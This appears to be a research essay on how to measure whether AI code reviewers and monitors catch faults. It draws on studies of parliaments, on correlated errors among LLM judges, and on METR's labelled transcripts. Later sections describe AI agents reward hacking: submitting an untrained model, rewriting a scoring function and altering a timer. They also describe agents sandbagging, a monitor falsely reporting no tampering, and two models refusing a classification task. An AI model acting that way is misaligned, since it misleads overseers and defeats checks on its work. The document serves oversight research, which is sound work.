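Russell, Gover and Wollter (2016), in *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?*, analysed the 4,361 amendments that ministers and other parliamentarians proposed to 12 British government bills between 2005 and 2012, and drew on more than 120 interviews. Ministers proposed 886 amendments, and parliament agreed to 839, or 95%. Other parliamentarians proposed 3,475. Parliament agreed to 125 of these but later overturned 99, leaving 26, or less than 1%. On these figures, the government appears to have amended its own bills with little influence from other parliamentarians.

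The figures are misleading because they record who proposed an amendment, not who had the idea. Typically, a member proposes a change, the minister promises to think about it, and the member withdraws the proposal. Later the minister proposes a very similar government amendment, which passes. The official record then counts the member's amendment as a failure and the government's as a success.

In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, Russell, Gover and colleagues linked each amendment to any others with a similar effect at earlier or later stages, to recover the missing influence. They called each chain a strand, and the longest ran through 13 stages. One strand began with two House of Commons committee chairs who wanted a bill on corporate manslaughter to cover deaths in custody. A cross-party group in the House of Lords took up the proposal, and the government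 eventually reversed its position.

The 4,361 amendments formed 2,050 strands, and 476 of those strands contributed to a change in policy. Someone outside the government had started 294 of the 476. The researchers also assessed the policy substance of each amendment, and a second person checked every decision. They judged that 69% of government amendments had little policy substance, and found that 60% of the rest followed pressure from parliamentarians outside the government.

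A count that stops when the review ends can also miss changes the reviewer caused. Thompson, in *Do committees make a difference?*, studied 139 committees that examined bills in the House of Commons over ten years. The government had proposed 99% of the amendments that succeeded in committee. But at the next stage, each bill had an average of ten changes that ministers had agreed to make while in committee.

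Many of the failed amendments were never meant to pass. Opposition members told Russell and colleagues that they proposed some only to make a minister explain a clause, and that some would have made the bill nonsensical. A code reviewer's question about why a program retries a request three times may likewise get a good answer without leading to a change in the code. An overseer should count questions separately from requests, or a reviewer that asks useful questions will look ineffective.

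### Why bills changed in the Duma

The Westminster researchers found influence that the amendment record did not show. In Russia, Noble found heavily amended bills and traced the amendments to sources other than the legislators.

A parliament that only rubber-stamps bills would pass them unaltered. In an article for The Conversation, Noble cited OECD data on budgets in 33 non-democracies. About three quarters of the states that supplied data said that spending figures had changed on the way through parliament. Noble also compared the original and final texts of 837 bills that the Russian government or president had submitted and that became law between 2008 and 2013. Most had changed, some drastically. One bill arrived in the Duma, the lower house, in June 2013 as two pages about registering aircraft, and by October it was a 65-page law on complex details of taxation.

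Other researchers had taken such changes as a sign that legislators in authoritarian states have some power. Noble tested this with a statistical analysis of which factors went with larger changes, and with case studies that followed individual bills and the people involved. Both led him to conclude that the changes came from disputes within the executive. Ministers in a hurry sometimes introduced a bill before they had finished negotiating it. Others, left out of the cabinet's discussions, learned of a colleague's bill only when it reached parliament, and fought it there. The deputies could ratify whatever the ministers settled on.

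The Duma could still matter under these conditions. In *Authoritarian Amendments* (2020), Noble argued that rival factions used the legislative process to find out what each other were doing and to hold each other to their agreements. Parliament gave the factions a time and place to object, even if its own members did not.

AI review can have the same effect. While a submission waits for its verdict, an automated test may fail, a human colleague may notice a problem, or the author may recheck its own work. The submission then improves during review, but the reviewer has contributed only a delay, and a mandatory one-hour wait could provide the same benefit.

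### Tracing a change in AI review

A change counts as evidence of scrutiny only if the reviewer caused it. To establish that, an overseer needs a record of both the version the author first submitted and the version the reviewer approved. For a permission request, these are the command the agent first asked to run and the command it eventually ran. In the snapshot from OpenAI, the four cases in which Codex took a safer route after a denial would therefore count as amendments. The overseer should also record when an author withdraws a submission because of the reviewer's comments. Russell (2015), in *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament*, counts bills that ministers drop under pressure as evidence of parliamentary influence, although a dropped bill contains no amendments.

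Software can do the comparison. Dixon and Jones (2018), in *Mapping Mutations in Legislation*, compared successive versions of British bills much as programmers compare versions of a program, and calculated how much each bill had changed:

share of lines changed = (lines deleted + lines added) / (lines deleted + lines added + lines unchanged)

An edited line counts as one deletion and one addition, however small the edit. The formula measures how much text changed, which can be very different from how much the change matters. Reformatting an entire file would score close to 100%. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" on one line of a long file would score close to 0%, yet it might fix a serious bug.

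The overseer therefore also has to sort the changes into cosmetic and substantive. In code, a change is cosmetic if the program behaves exactly as before, for example when someone renames a variable or rewords a code comment. Cosmetic changes can make code easier to maintain, but a reviewer that prompts only cosmetic changes offers no protection against faults. Whoever sorts the changes should not know who asked for each one.

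The overseer next traces each substantive change to its origin, which the Westminster method of strands makes manageable. The overseer searches the reviewer's comments, the test results, messages from people, and the author's own notes for the earliest proposal that would have had the same effect. If the author had already written down a plan to make the change, the reviewer gets no credit for asking for it later. The search should continue past the approval, because a reviewer may approve a submission on the understanding that the author will fix something in the next one.

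Even a change the reviewer asked for may leave the fault in place. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The programmer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still lets zero through. The code the reviewer commented on has changed and the function now rejects −3, but it is still wrong. The programmer fixes it in a later version, and then a change elsewhere in the program makes it accept zero again.

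Alenezi built artificial histories of small programs containing 441 such review concerns and tested different rules for deciding when a concern had been resolved. One rule, which treated a concern as resolved once the commented lines had changed, was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the fault was still present. Another stopped checking after the first successful test, so it missed every fault that came back. Real projects may have fewer incomplete repairs than these constructed histories. An overseer can avoid both mistakes by writing a test for the whole fault, confirming that the original submission fails it and the approved one passes, and rerunning the test whenever the relevant code changes.

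Finally, the author might have repaired the fault without the reviewer. To find out, an overseer can restore an AI author to the moment of submission and withhold the reviewer's comments. The author should still get another turn to revise its work, and any test results or human messages it originally received. Otherwise the comparison would credit the reviewer for fixes the author would have made on a second look. A model's output varies from run to run, so the overseer should repeat the test several times for each submission.

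### An amendment rate of 40%

Suppose an AI reviewer handles 200 submissions, and 80 of them change before approval. The amendment rate is 40%, which makes the reviewer look attentive.

In 30 of the 80, the only changes are to formatting, names and explanatory notes. The other 50 have a substantive change. The overseer traces 9 of these 50 to failed automated tests, 3 to a human colleague, and 8 to plans that the author had written down before the review. The reviewer was the first to ask for the change in the remaining 30 of the 50.

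Tests then show that 18 of the 30 changes removed a real fault. In another 5, the reviewer had noticed a real fault but the author did not fully repair it, and in the other 7 the original code had been fine. The overseer runs the author ten times on each of the 18 submissions without the reviewer's comments. The author repairs the fault in 60 of the 180 runs, or a third, so we would expect it to repair about 6 of the 18 faults without the comments.

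| What the overseer counts | Submissions | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed before approval | 80 | 40% |
| Changed in substance | 50 | 25% |
| Reviewer first asked for the change | 30 | 15% |
| Change removed a real fault | 18 | 9% |
| Fault would have remained without the reviewer | about 12 | 6% |

A reviewer with an amendment rate of 10% would be more useful than this one if 15 of its 20 changes passed every check. The order of the checks also saves work, since the overseer has to run the laborious comparison for only 18 submissions.

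As with the denials in Codex, the overseer also needs to know how many faults there were to find, because 12 repairs would be 40% of 30 faults but only 20% of 60. The count leaves out faults that the reviewer stopped by rejecting a submission outright, and those the author avoided because it expected the reviewer to object.

### What happens to AI review comments in practice

Field researchers have found that developers ignore most comments from AI code reviewers. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 22,326 comments that 16 review tools had made in 178 projects on GitHub, where developers store and review code. Four of the tools had enough usable data for a closer comparison with human reviewers from the same projects.

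For each comment, the researchers compared the file that the reviewer saw with the version that finally went into the project. One language model judged whether the comment contained a specific suggestion, and another judged whether the later changes carried out at least part of it. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models correctly judged whether authors had acted on a comment about 91.5% of the time.

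| Reviewer | File contents changed after the comment | Author acted on the comment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 15.7% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (CodeRabbit) | 45.4% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 49.7% | 6.5% |
| Human reviewers | 88.5% | 60.0% |

The two columns show why attribution matters. Files changed slightly more often after comments from ai-codereviewer than after comments from CodeRabbit's tool, but code authors did what ai-codereviewer suggested only about a third as often. Most of the changes that followed its comments were about something else.

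About 40% of the comments from ChatGPT-CodeReview gave authors little to act on, because they made no suggestion or only a vague one, such as to test thoroughly. Authors more often acted on comments that were short, included code, or came from a review that a developer had specifically requested. These tools ran on models now several generations old, so current reviewers may do better.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between AI and human reviewers in a larger and more recent data set of 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. More than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement, such as to style, clarity or structure. Human reviewers also asked questions, discussed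 tests and explained how things worked.

Zhong and colleagues measured code before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions and found that those from AI agents were associated with significantly larger increases in size and complexity. A fix sometimes needs extra code, so these suggestions may still have been good, but adoption alone doesn't show that they were. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which reviews of agent-written code focused more on style than on deeper problems.

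Some published figures are much higher. Alenezi cites a report from one company, Beko, that 73.8% of its automated review comments were resolved, but *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which 60–70% of comments from language models stayed unresolved. The figures may differ partly in what they count as "resolved", since many platforms let a developer mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. Alenezi warns against treating such rates as evidence that problems were fixed.

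None of these figures measures what would have happened without the reviewer, because Sun et al. and Zhong et al. observed ordinary projects, where each submission went through review only once. Agents also rarely reviewed code written by agents. They did so in only 928 of the 278,790 conversations (0.3%), and in 872 of those the agent was reviewing its own code.

### Authors that accept every comment

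The developers in these studies were mostly human and felt free to ignore the reviewer. An AI author may instead defer to the reviewer and make every requested change, in which case a high adoption rate is no longer evidence that the comments were good.

An overseer can test for this by giving the author some comments that report nonexistent faults. Suppose the author acts on 95% of valid comments and 90% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, its acceptance of a comment multiplies the odds that the comment was valid by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. If it acted on only 10% of false comments, its acceptance would multiply the odds by 9.5. With a compliant author, the overseer therefore has to check directly whether each change removed a real fault.

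A compliant author also leaves part of the work unreviewed. When the author makes the reviewer's proposed change without question, the reviewer ends up approving its own suggestion. If the suggestion was wrong, neither system is likely to notice. In the example of 200 submissions, the author changed sound code 7 times because the reviewer asked it to, and some of those changes could have introduced new faults. A different reviewer should examine such changes, especially if the original reviewer earns a reward for each objection it raises.

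## Who disagrees, and about what

Two reviewers can reject the same number of submissions and cause the same number of repairs, even if one of them objects only when it is easy. The totals don't show this difference, so an overseer has to check which submissions each reviewer objects to. Political scientists have studied the same problem in Vietnam, where the ruling party lets members of parliament criticise ministers within limits.

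### Questions in Vietnam's National Assembly

Vietnam has a single legal party. Twice a year, delegates to its National Assembly question ministers on live television. Malesky and Schuler (2010), in *Nodding or Needling*, analysed transcripts of the 776 questions that delegates put to 13 ministers in four of these sessions after the 2007 election.

Malesky and Schuler coded a question as critical if its wording passed negative judgement on the performance of a minister, a ministry or the national government. For example, they counted it as critical when one delegate told the planning minister that only 20% of 13,474 state-funded projects were complete and that the rest were causing "loss, waste and debt". They did not count a question that merely gave a minister the chance to describe a pet project. Because such coding is partly subjective, they also had journalists from four news outlets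 rate every question on a four-point scale, and most of their findings held up with those ratings.

By this standard 31% of the questions were critical, but all 776 questions came from 162 of the 493 delegates. The other two thirds, known in Vietnam as "nodding delegates", asked nothing in any of the four sessions.

Some kinds of delegates were more likely to be critics than others. Central bodies in Hanoi nominate about a third of the delegates, and the provinces nominate the rest. Some delegates in each group serve full-time. Malesky and Schuler estimated how each group behaved, controlling for age, education, career and province.

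| Delegates | Number | Questions per delegate | Critical share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, full-time | 67 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Local, part-time | 273 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Central, full-time | 73 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Central, part-time | 80 | 0.9 | 10% |

In American state legislatures, longer sessions were associated with closer review. In Vietnam, full-time delegates were more critical only if they were local delegates, who run offices in their provinces and regularly meet voters. Full-time central delegates have as much time and often more expertise, but they work in Hanoi among the leaders they would have to criticise, and Malesky and Schuler thought they had the most to lose. Delegates were also more critical if they had won narrowly or if their provinces depended less on money from the central government.

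The last column of the table counts a silent delegate as 0% critical. When Malesky and Schuler left out the silent delegates, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence about who speaks up than about how critical the speakers are.

The share of critical questions also varied with the subject. Fewer than a quarter of the questions to the agriculture and industry ministers were critical, compared with 58% of those to the finance minister during the 2008 economic crisis.

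The party sets the limits of this criticism. It vets candidates, and advocating a multi-party system is taboo. Election officials place favoured central candidates in districts with weak opponents. When the leadership wanted Hanoi to absorb the neighbouring province of Ha Tay, many delegates attacked the plan in debate, but the leadership won the vote with the support of delegates who had stayed silent. Malesky and Schuler concluded that the party could increase or reduce criticism by changing how many delegates are local, full-time or in competitive seats. The criticism was real and sometimes had consequences, but most of it came from people who could not block anything the leadership cared about.

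An AI reviewer's developer has similar control. It writes the instructions, chooses which behavior training rewards, and decides whether an objection can stop a release or only adds a comment. A reviewer can raise a healthy number of objections without ever objecting to anything important.

### The effect of publicity

Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested whether publicity would make delegates more active. In early 2010 the online newspaper VietnamNet created web pages for 144 randomly selected delegates. During the June session, which rejected the high-speed railway, each page showed what the delegate had said and a scorecard that included the number of critical questions. Another 318 delegates served as a control group.

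On average, the pages had no detectable effect, but delegates from provinces with few internet connections had little reason to worry about a web page. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about 8 internet subscriptions per 100 residents, delegates with pages asked roughly one fewer question than in the previous session, and the critical share of their questions fell by more than 12 percentage points, both measured relative to the change in the control group.

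The same exposed delegates gave more speeches in debates on draft laws, where they could show effort without embarrassing a minister. Publicity seems to have moved their activity from a sensitive setting to a safe one. Counting speeches and questions together would have hidden most of this shift.

The evidence for this shift is weaker than a full experiment would provide, because Malesky and colleagues randomised which delegates got web pages but not internet access. Some other feature of the big cities could explain why delegates there reacted differently, though the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for wealth, population and several other differences between provinces. The delegates also had reason to be cautious. Those with pages were 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011, mainly because officials either did not renominate them or put them in harder districts.

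### Roll rates

Researchers who study the US Congress measure dissent by how often a group loses. A party is "rolled" when most of its members vote against a measure that passes anyway. The party's roll rate is the share of votes on which this happens.

In the House of Representatives, the majority party is almost never rolled on final passage, which happens when most of its members vote against a bill that passes. Its leaders largely decide which bills reach a final vote, and they hold back those that most of their members oppose. A low roll rate at that stage is a sign of control over the agenda and doesn't show that the party's members agreed with everything proposed.

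The political scientists Daniel Magleby, Nathan Monroe and Gregory Robinson have studied why roll rates look different on amendments. Members voting on final passage choose between the bill and existing law, while members voting on an amendment choose between two versions of the bill, one of which the majority's committee has usually written. Leaders who let other members propose amendments can face votes they would never have scheduled, and lose some of them.

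For the minority party, the difference can be reversed. It often votes against the majority's bills and loses, which raises its roll rate on final passage. But many amendments are its own proposals, and when one fails, the minority has voted yes and lost, which does not count as a roll. A minority that constantly loses can therefore have a low roll rate on amendments.

The roll rate can mislead in the same way when a panel of AI reviewers votes on submissions. Suppose a security reviewer asks for a change, the other reviewers refuse, and the security reviewer then votes to approve the unchanged code. Its roll rate is zero because it cast no rejection for the panel to overrule, even though the panel refused its request. The overseer should count refused requests as well as overruled rejections.

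A roll rate of zero may mean that the reviewer never objects, that the panel always follows it, or that the author fixes every fault before the final vote. A high roll rate may mean that the reviewer is the only one to see a problem, or that it is raising false alarms. Submissions that passed despite an objection are good candidates for human expert review, since there are usually few of them and the expert can start from the objection.

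### Sorting an AI reviewer's rejections

Suppose reviewers E and F see the same 400 code submissions and each rejects 40. A human expert has examined all 400 and sorted them by the worst problem in each and by how much damage the code could do if it failed.

| Submissions | Number | Rejected by E | Rejected by F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault, high-stakes code | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Serious fault, low-stakes code | 20 | 16 | 10 |
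| Style problem only | 60 | 6 | 26 |
| No problem | 300 | 2 | 2 |

Both reviewers approve 90% of the work, and neither rejects clean submissions often. But F stops only 12 of the 40 serious faults, and 2 of the 20 in high-stakes code.

**Do the rejections target serious faults or only style?** The overseer should compare the rejection rate for submissions with serious faults to the rate for those with only style problems. Style problems are usually more common, so even a good reviewer may object mostly to style. In the example, E rejects 80% of submissions with serious faults and 10% of those with only style problems, while F rejects 30% and 43%. Someone other than the reviewer should rate how serious each fault is, because a reviewer can describe a misnamed variable as a critical risk.

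**Does the reviewer object to high-stakes items or only to low-stakes ones?** Rejecting a demo script has little effect, but rejecting a change to a payment system may delay a release. A reviewer whose training penalised delays might learn to object mainly where nobody minds. F's record fits this pattern, though the high-stakes code may also have been harder to understand. To separate the two explanations, the overseer can submit the same faulty code twice, described once as part of a prototype and once as part of a payment system. The reviewer should be at least as strict when the code is described as part of a payment system. If it is more lenient, the difficulty of the code can't be the reason.

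Weak authors submit more faulty work, so a reviewer should reject their work more often. A test for deference therefore has to compare how often the reviewer catches equally serious faults from weak and strong authors. A reviewer that catches 80% of a small model's faults and 20% of a leading model's may be going by reputation, but the leading model's faults may also be subtler. Ruling that out takes an experiment that changes the author labels on the work, as does finding out whether a reviewer favours its own output.

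**Do verdicts change when the reviewer knows it is watched?** The overseer can give the reviewer identical submissions, tell it at random that a person will or won't check its verdict, and compare the results. If the reviewer catches more serious faults when it expects a check, then the catch rate in an announced audit overstates how well it does when nobody is checking. If it only makes more remarks about style, it resembles the delegates who gave extra speeches on draft laws. The average effect in the Vietnamese experiment was zero, which is a reason to break the results down by severity and stakes.

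We can't predict from that experiment which way being watched would shift an AI reviewer's verdicts, because the delegates feared for their careers and a model has no career. A model may also suspect a test, whatever its instructions say about who is watching. If its verdicts stay the same whether or not it is told that someone is watching, the reviewer may be consistent, or it may have assumed both times that someone would check.

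All four comparisons need many rejections. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the reviewer denied seven requests, too few to break down by severity, stakes and author. Anyone overseeing such a reviewer would have to pool many months of records or add test cases.

### Why a second approval may add little

An overseer who doubts one reviewer can add others and treat their agreement as stronger evidence. The more often the reviewers make mistakes on the same submissions, the less their agreement adds.

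Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faulty submissions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the rate is higher:

share of faults that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. With m at 20% and r at 0.6, both reviewers miss the same 13.6% of faults. Out of 100 faulty submissions, the first reviewer lets 20 through, and the second would approve about 14 of those 20, compared with 4 if their misses were independent.

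Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so for each pair the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer.

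On the smaller leaderboard, pairs of models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed the random rate too, and not all of the excess is specific to AI.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Using reviewers from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different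 mistakes.

### A measure of similarity

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a more refined measure of how much two models agree. An older measure, error consistency, compares only whether each model is right or wrong on each question, so it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts them as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it distinguishes a model that barely prefers its answer from one that is certain.

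The measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 means they always agree.

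Suppose two models are always certain of their answers and each is right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85% of the questions, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. The raw 85% agreement overstates how alike they are, because much of it comes from both being right.

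Goel and colleagues applied the measure to more than 100 models with publicly available weights. As models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar to those of equally capable models from other developers. The researchers also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. They warned that people will rely more on AI reviewers as mistakes become harder for humans to detect, and that oversight could suffer correlated failures if models' mistakes keep becoming more similar.

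### The effective number of reviewers

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into a number of reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The formula is based on how much an average varies by chance. If each reviewer's errors have variance v, the average over n independent reviewers has variance v/n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1) × r, because the reviewers' errors cancel out less. The effective number is the number of independent reviewers whose average would have the same variance.

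For nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.6, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6) = 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6.

| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The effective number of reviewers never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between reviewers, no matter how many the overseer adds. With a correlation of 0.6 the limit is 1.67, so going from nine reviewers to a hundred barely raises the effective number.

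In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

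The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges.

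Kohli tested whether the models fail together because some items are hard for everyone. After grouping items by how much the human annotators had disagreed, Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% with finer groups. However, the items came from a collection built to study human disagreement, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not choose. Code review might show less correlation because a program either passes a test or fails it.

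Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did.

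Hossain and colleagues made ten weaker judges by giving each of five small open-weight models two different prompts. These judges were more independent, with an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The small models' errors also overlapped little with those of the frontier models, so adding five small-model judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

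More independence did not always make the panel more accurate. On RewardBench, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% by themselves. On a safety benchmark, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, and accuracy also depends on how good the individual judges are.

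The average correlation can also mislead when only some reviewers share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that if errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority's verdicts become less reliable. An overseer should therefore check which reviewers fail together and on what. Calculating the correlation separately for faulty and sound submissions also helps, because reviewers that raise false alarms on different submissions but miss the same faults can have a modest overall correlation and still be a poor safeguard.

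### Shared error without deference

The models in these studies had no opportunity to defer to one another, although their agreement on wrong answers can look like deference. Kohli put each item to every model separately, and Kim and colleagues used answers that models had given independently on leaderboards. The models resemble Goldman's two experts who never speak to each other but had the same teacher.

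Both causes may be present in a working panel, since an earlier review can sway a later reviewer. To separate them, an overseer can run the panel with each verdict hidden from the other reviewers and calculate the correlation between the reviewers' errors, then repeat the run on the same submissions with earlier verdicts visible. Any rise in the correlation is due to influence.

Suppose the errors of nine reviewers have a correlation of 0.4 when the verdicts are hidden and 0.6 when they are visible. Shared error alone reduces the panel from nine effective reviewers to 2.1, and influence reduces it further to 1.6. Hiding the verdicts would be worth doing because it takes no extra effort, but it would recover only about half a reviewer. To recover the rest, the overseer would have to find reviewers that make different mistakes.

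An AI reviewer can make the same errors as the AI whose work it reviews. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and graded other models against its answers. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's company. The judge saw no arguments for the answers, so persuasion can't explain the inflation.

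When an AI reviewer has approved faulty work, the overseer can remove the author's explanation and ask for a new verdict. If the reviewer now rejects the work, the explanation had influenced it. If it approves again, the overseer can give the work, still without the explanation, to reviewers built on other models. If they find the fault, that suggests the original reviewer has a blind spot, which the author may share. If they all miss it, they may have the same blind spot, or the fault may be hard to see. A person or an automated test has to settle which.

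## Planting known faults

In a reviewer's ordinary work, nobody knows for certain which submissions were faulty, so the overseer has to rely on a second judge or an estimate. The overseer can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which it gives the reviewer a mixture of sound work and work with known faults. The share of faulty work the reviewer rejects is its catch rate, and the share of sound work it rejects is its false alarm rate.

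### Building the test

The cleanest version uses pairs. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took 193 correct records of agents working with patients' electronic health records and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies separately. Each reviewer's score was:

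paired discrimination = share of faulty copies rejected − share of their originals rejected

This is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, calculated on matched cases. A reviewer that rejects everything scores zero.

The subtraction was necessary. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of faulty copies whose answer was unchanged. Anyone who had tested them only on faulty work would have concluded that they caught roughly half the errors. When the judges also saw the agent's actions and the record system's responses, their discrimination on the same kind of error rose to 0.81, and they flagged only 7% of the correct records.

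A planted fault has to leave a trace in the material the reviewer receives, or the test can't measure the reviewer's judgement. Some faults leave no trace in any single submission. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one transcript at a time miss failures that are visible only across several.

Including sound cases also stops a reviewer from doing well just by raising alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded auditing models for finding behaviours planted in other models. Early versions of the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Changing the reward helped, but they still had to mix in models with nothing planted to keep false alarms low.

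A reviewer can also reject a faulty submission for the wrong reason, so the overseer should ask it to point to the fault. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a test in which monitors must identify cheating commands inserted into real transcripts of AI research agents. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and wrongly flagged ones.

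### METR's labelled transcripts

Most planted-fault tests use invented faults. In October 2025, METR (2025) released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection that includes real ones. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

METR was mainly interested in two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing what was asked. In one transcript, an agent asked to make a training program run faster submitted the untrained starting model as its result. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. One agent planned to act confused, make some reasoning errors and then submit a wrong formula.

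METR's staff found 103 cases of spontaneous reward hacking by searching existing transcripts for suspicious scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit". They used a model to help classify some of the transcripts, and a person reviewed every case they included. The same search found no deliberate sandbagging, so they instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. Because the model kept mentioning its instructions, they had another model edit those mentions out of its reasoning, changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". This and other prompting produced 1,505 transcripts.

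Contractors and METR employees reviewed 2,690 transcripts by hand, including 1,014 that they confirmed as harmless. Another 8,229 are probably harmless, but nobody checked them thoroughly.

METR then tested models as monitors on the reviewed transcripts. Each monitor read a transcript in pieces and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR set the cut-off to produce a 5% false alarm rate, roughly what its staff could follow up during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

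### The rerun with newer models

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test, prompted by METR's doubts about its own analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation. They used two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. (Hall and Thompson left the question of whether a model audits its own company's models fairly for later work.)

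All the auditors caught one case, in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. o3 noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function to pass every answer. It described the plan openly in its reasoning.

The auditors missed some reward hacking that OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, describes as subtle. But METR's earlier monitors had also missed obvious cases. One agent, asked to speed up a program, changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time, and labelled the change a "performance trick" in the code. The monitor, o4-mini, gave this a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

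Sandbagging is harder to catch because the work can look like an honest failure. METR found that monitors were noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging when they couldn't see the agents' reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code. A reviewer that catches four fifths of the sandbagging in MALT would probably do worse with an agent that didn't write down its intention to sandbag.

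### Refusals and missing verdicts

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the transcripts. They suspected that the models would have complied with a different prompt, but stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. Opus 5 was the best monitor in *Aligning Autoresearch*, so its refusal here doesn't show that it can't review misconduct.

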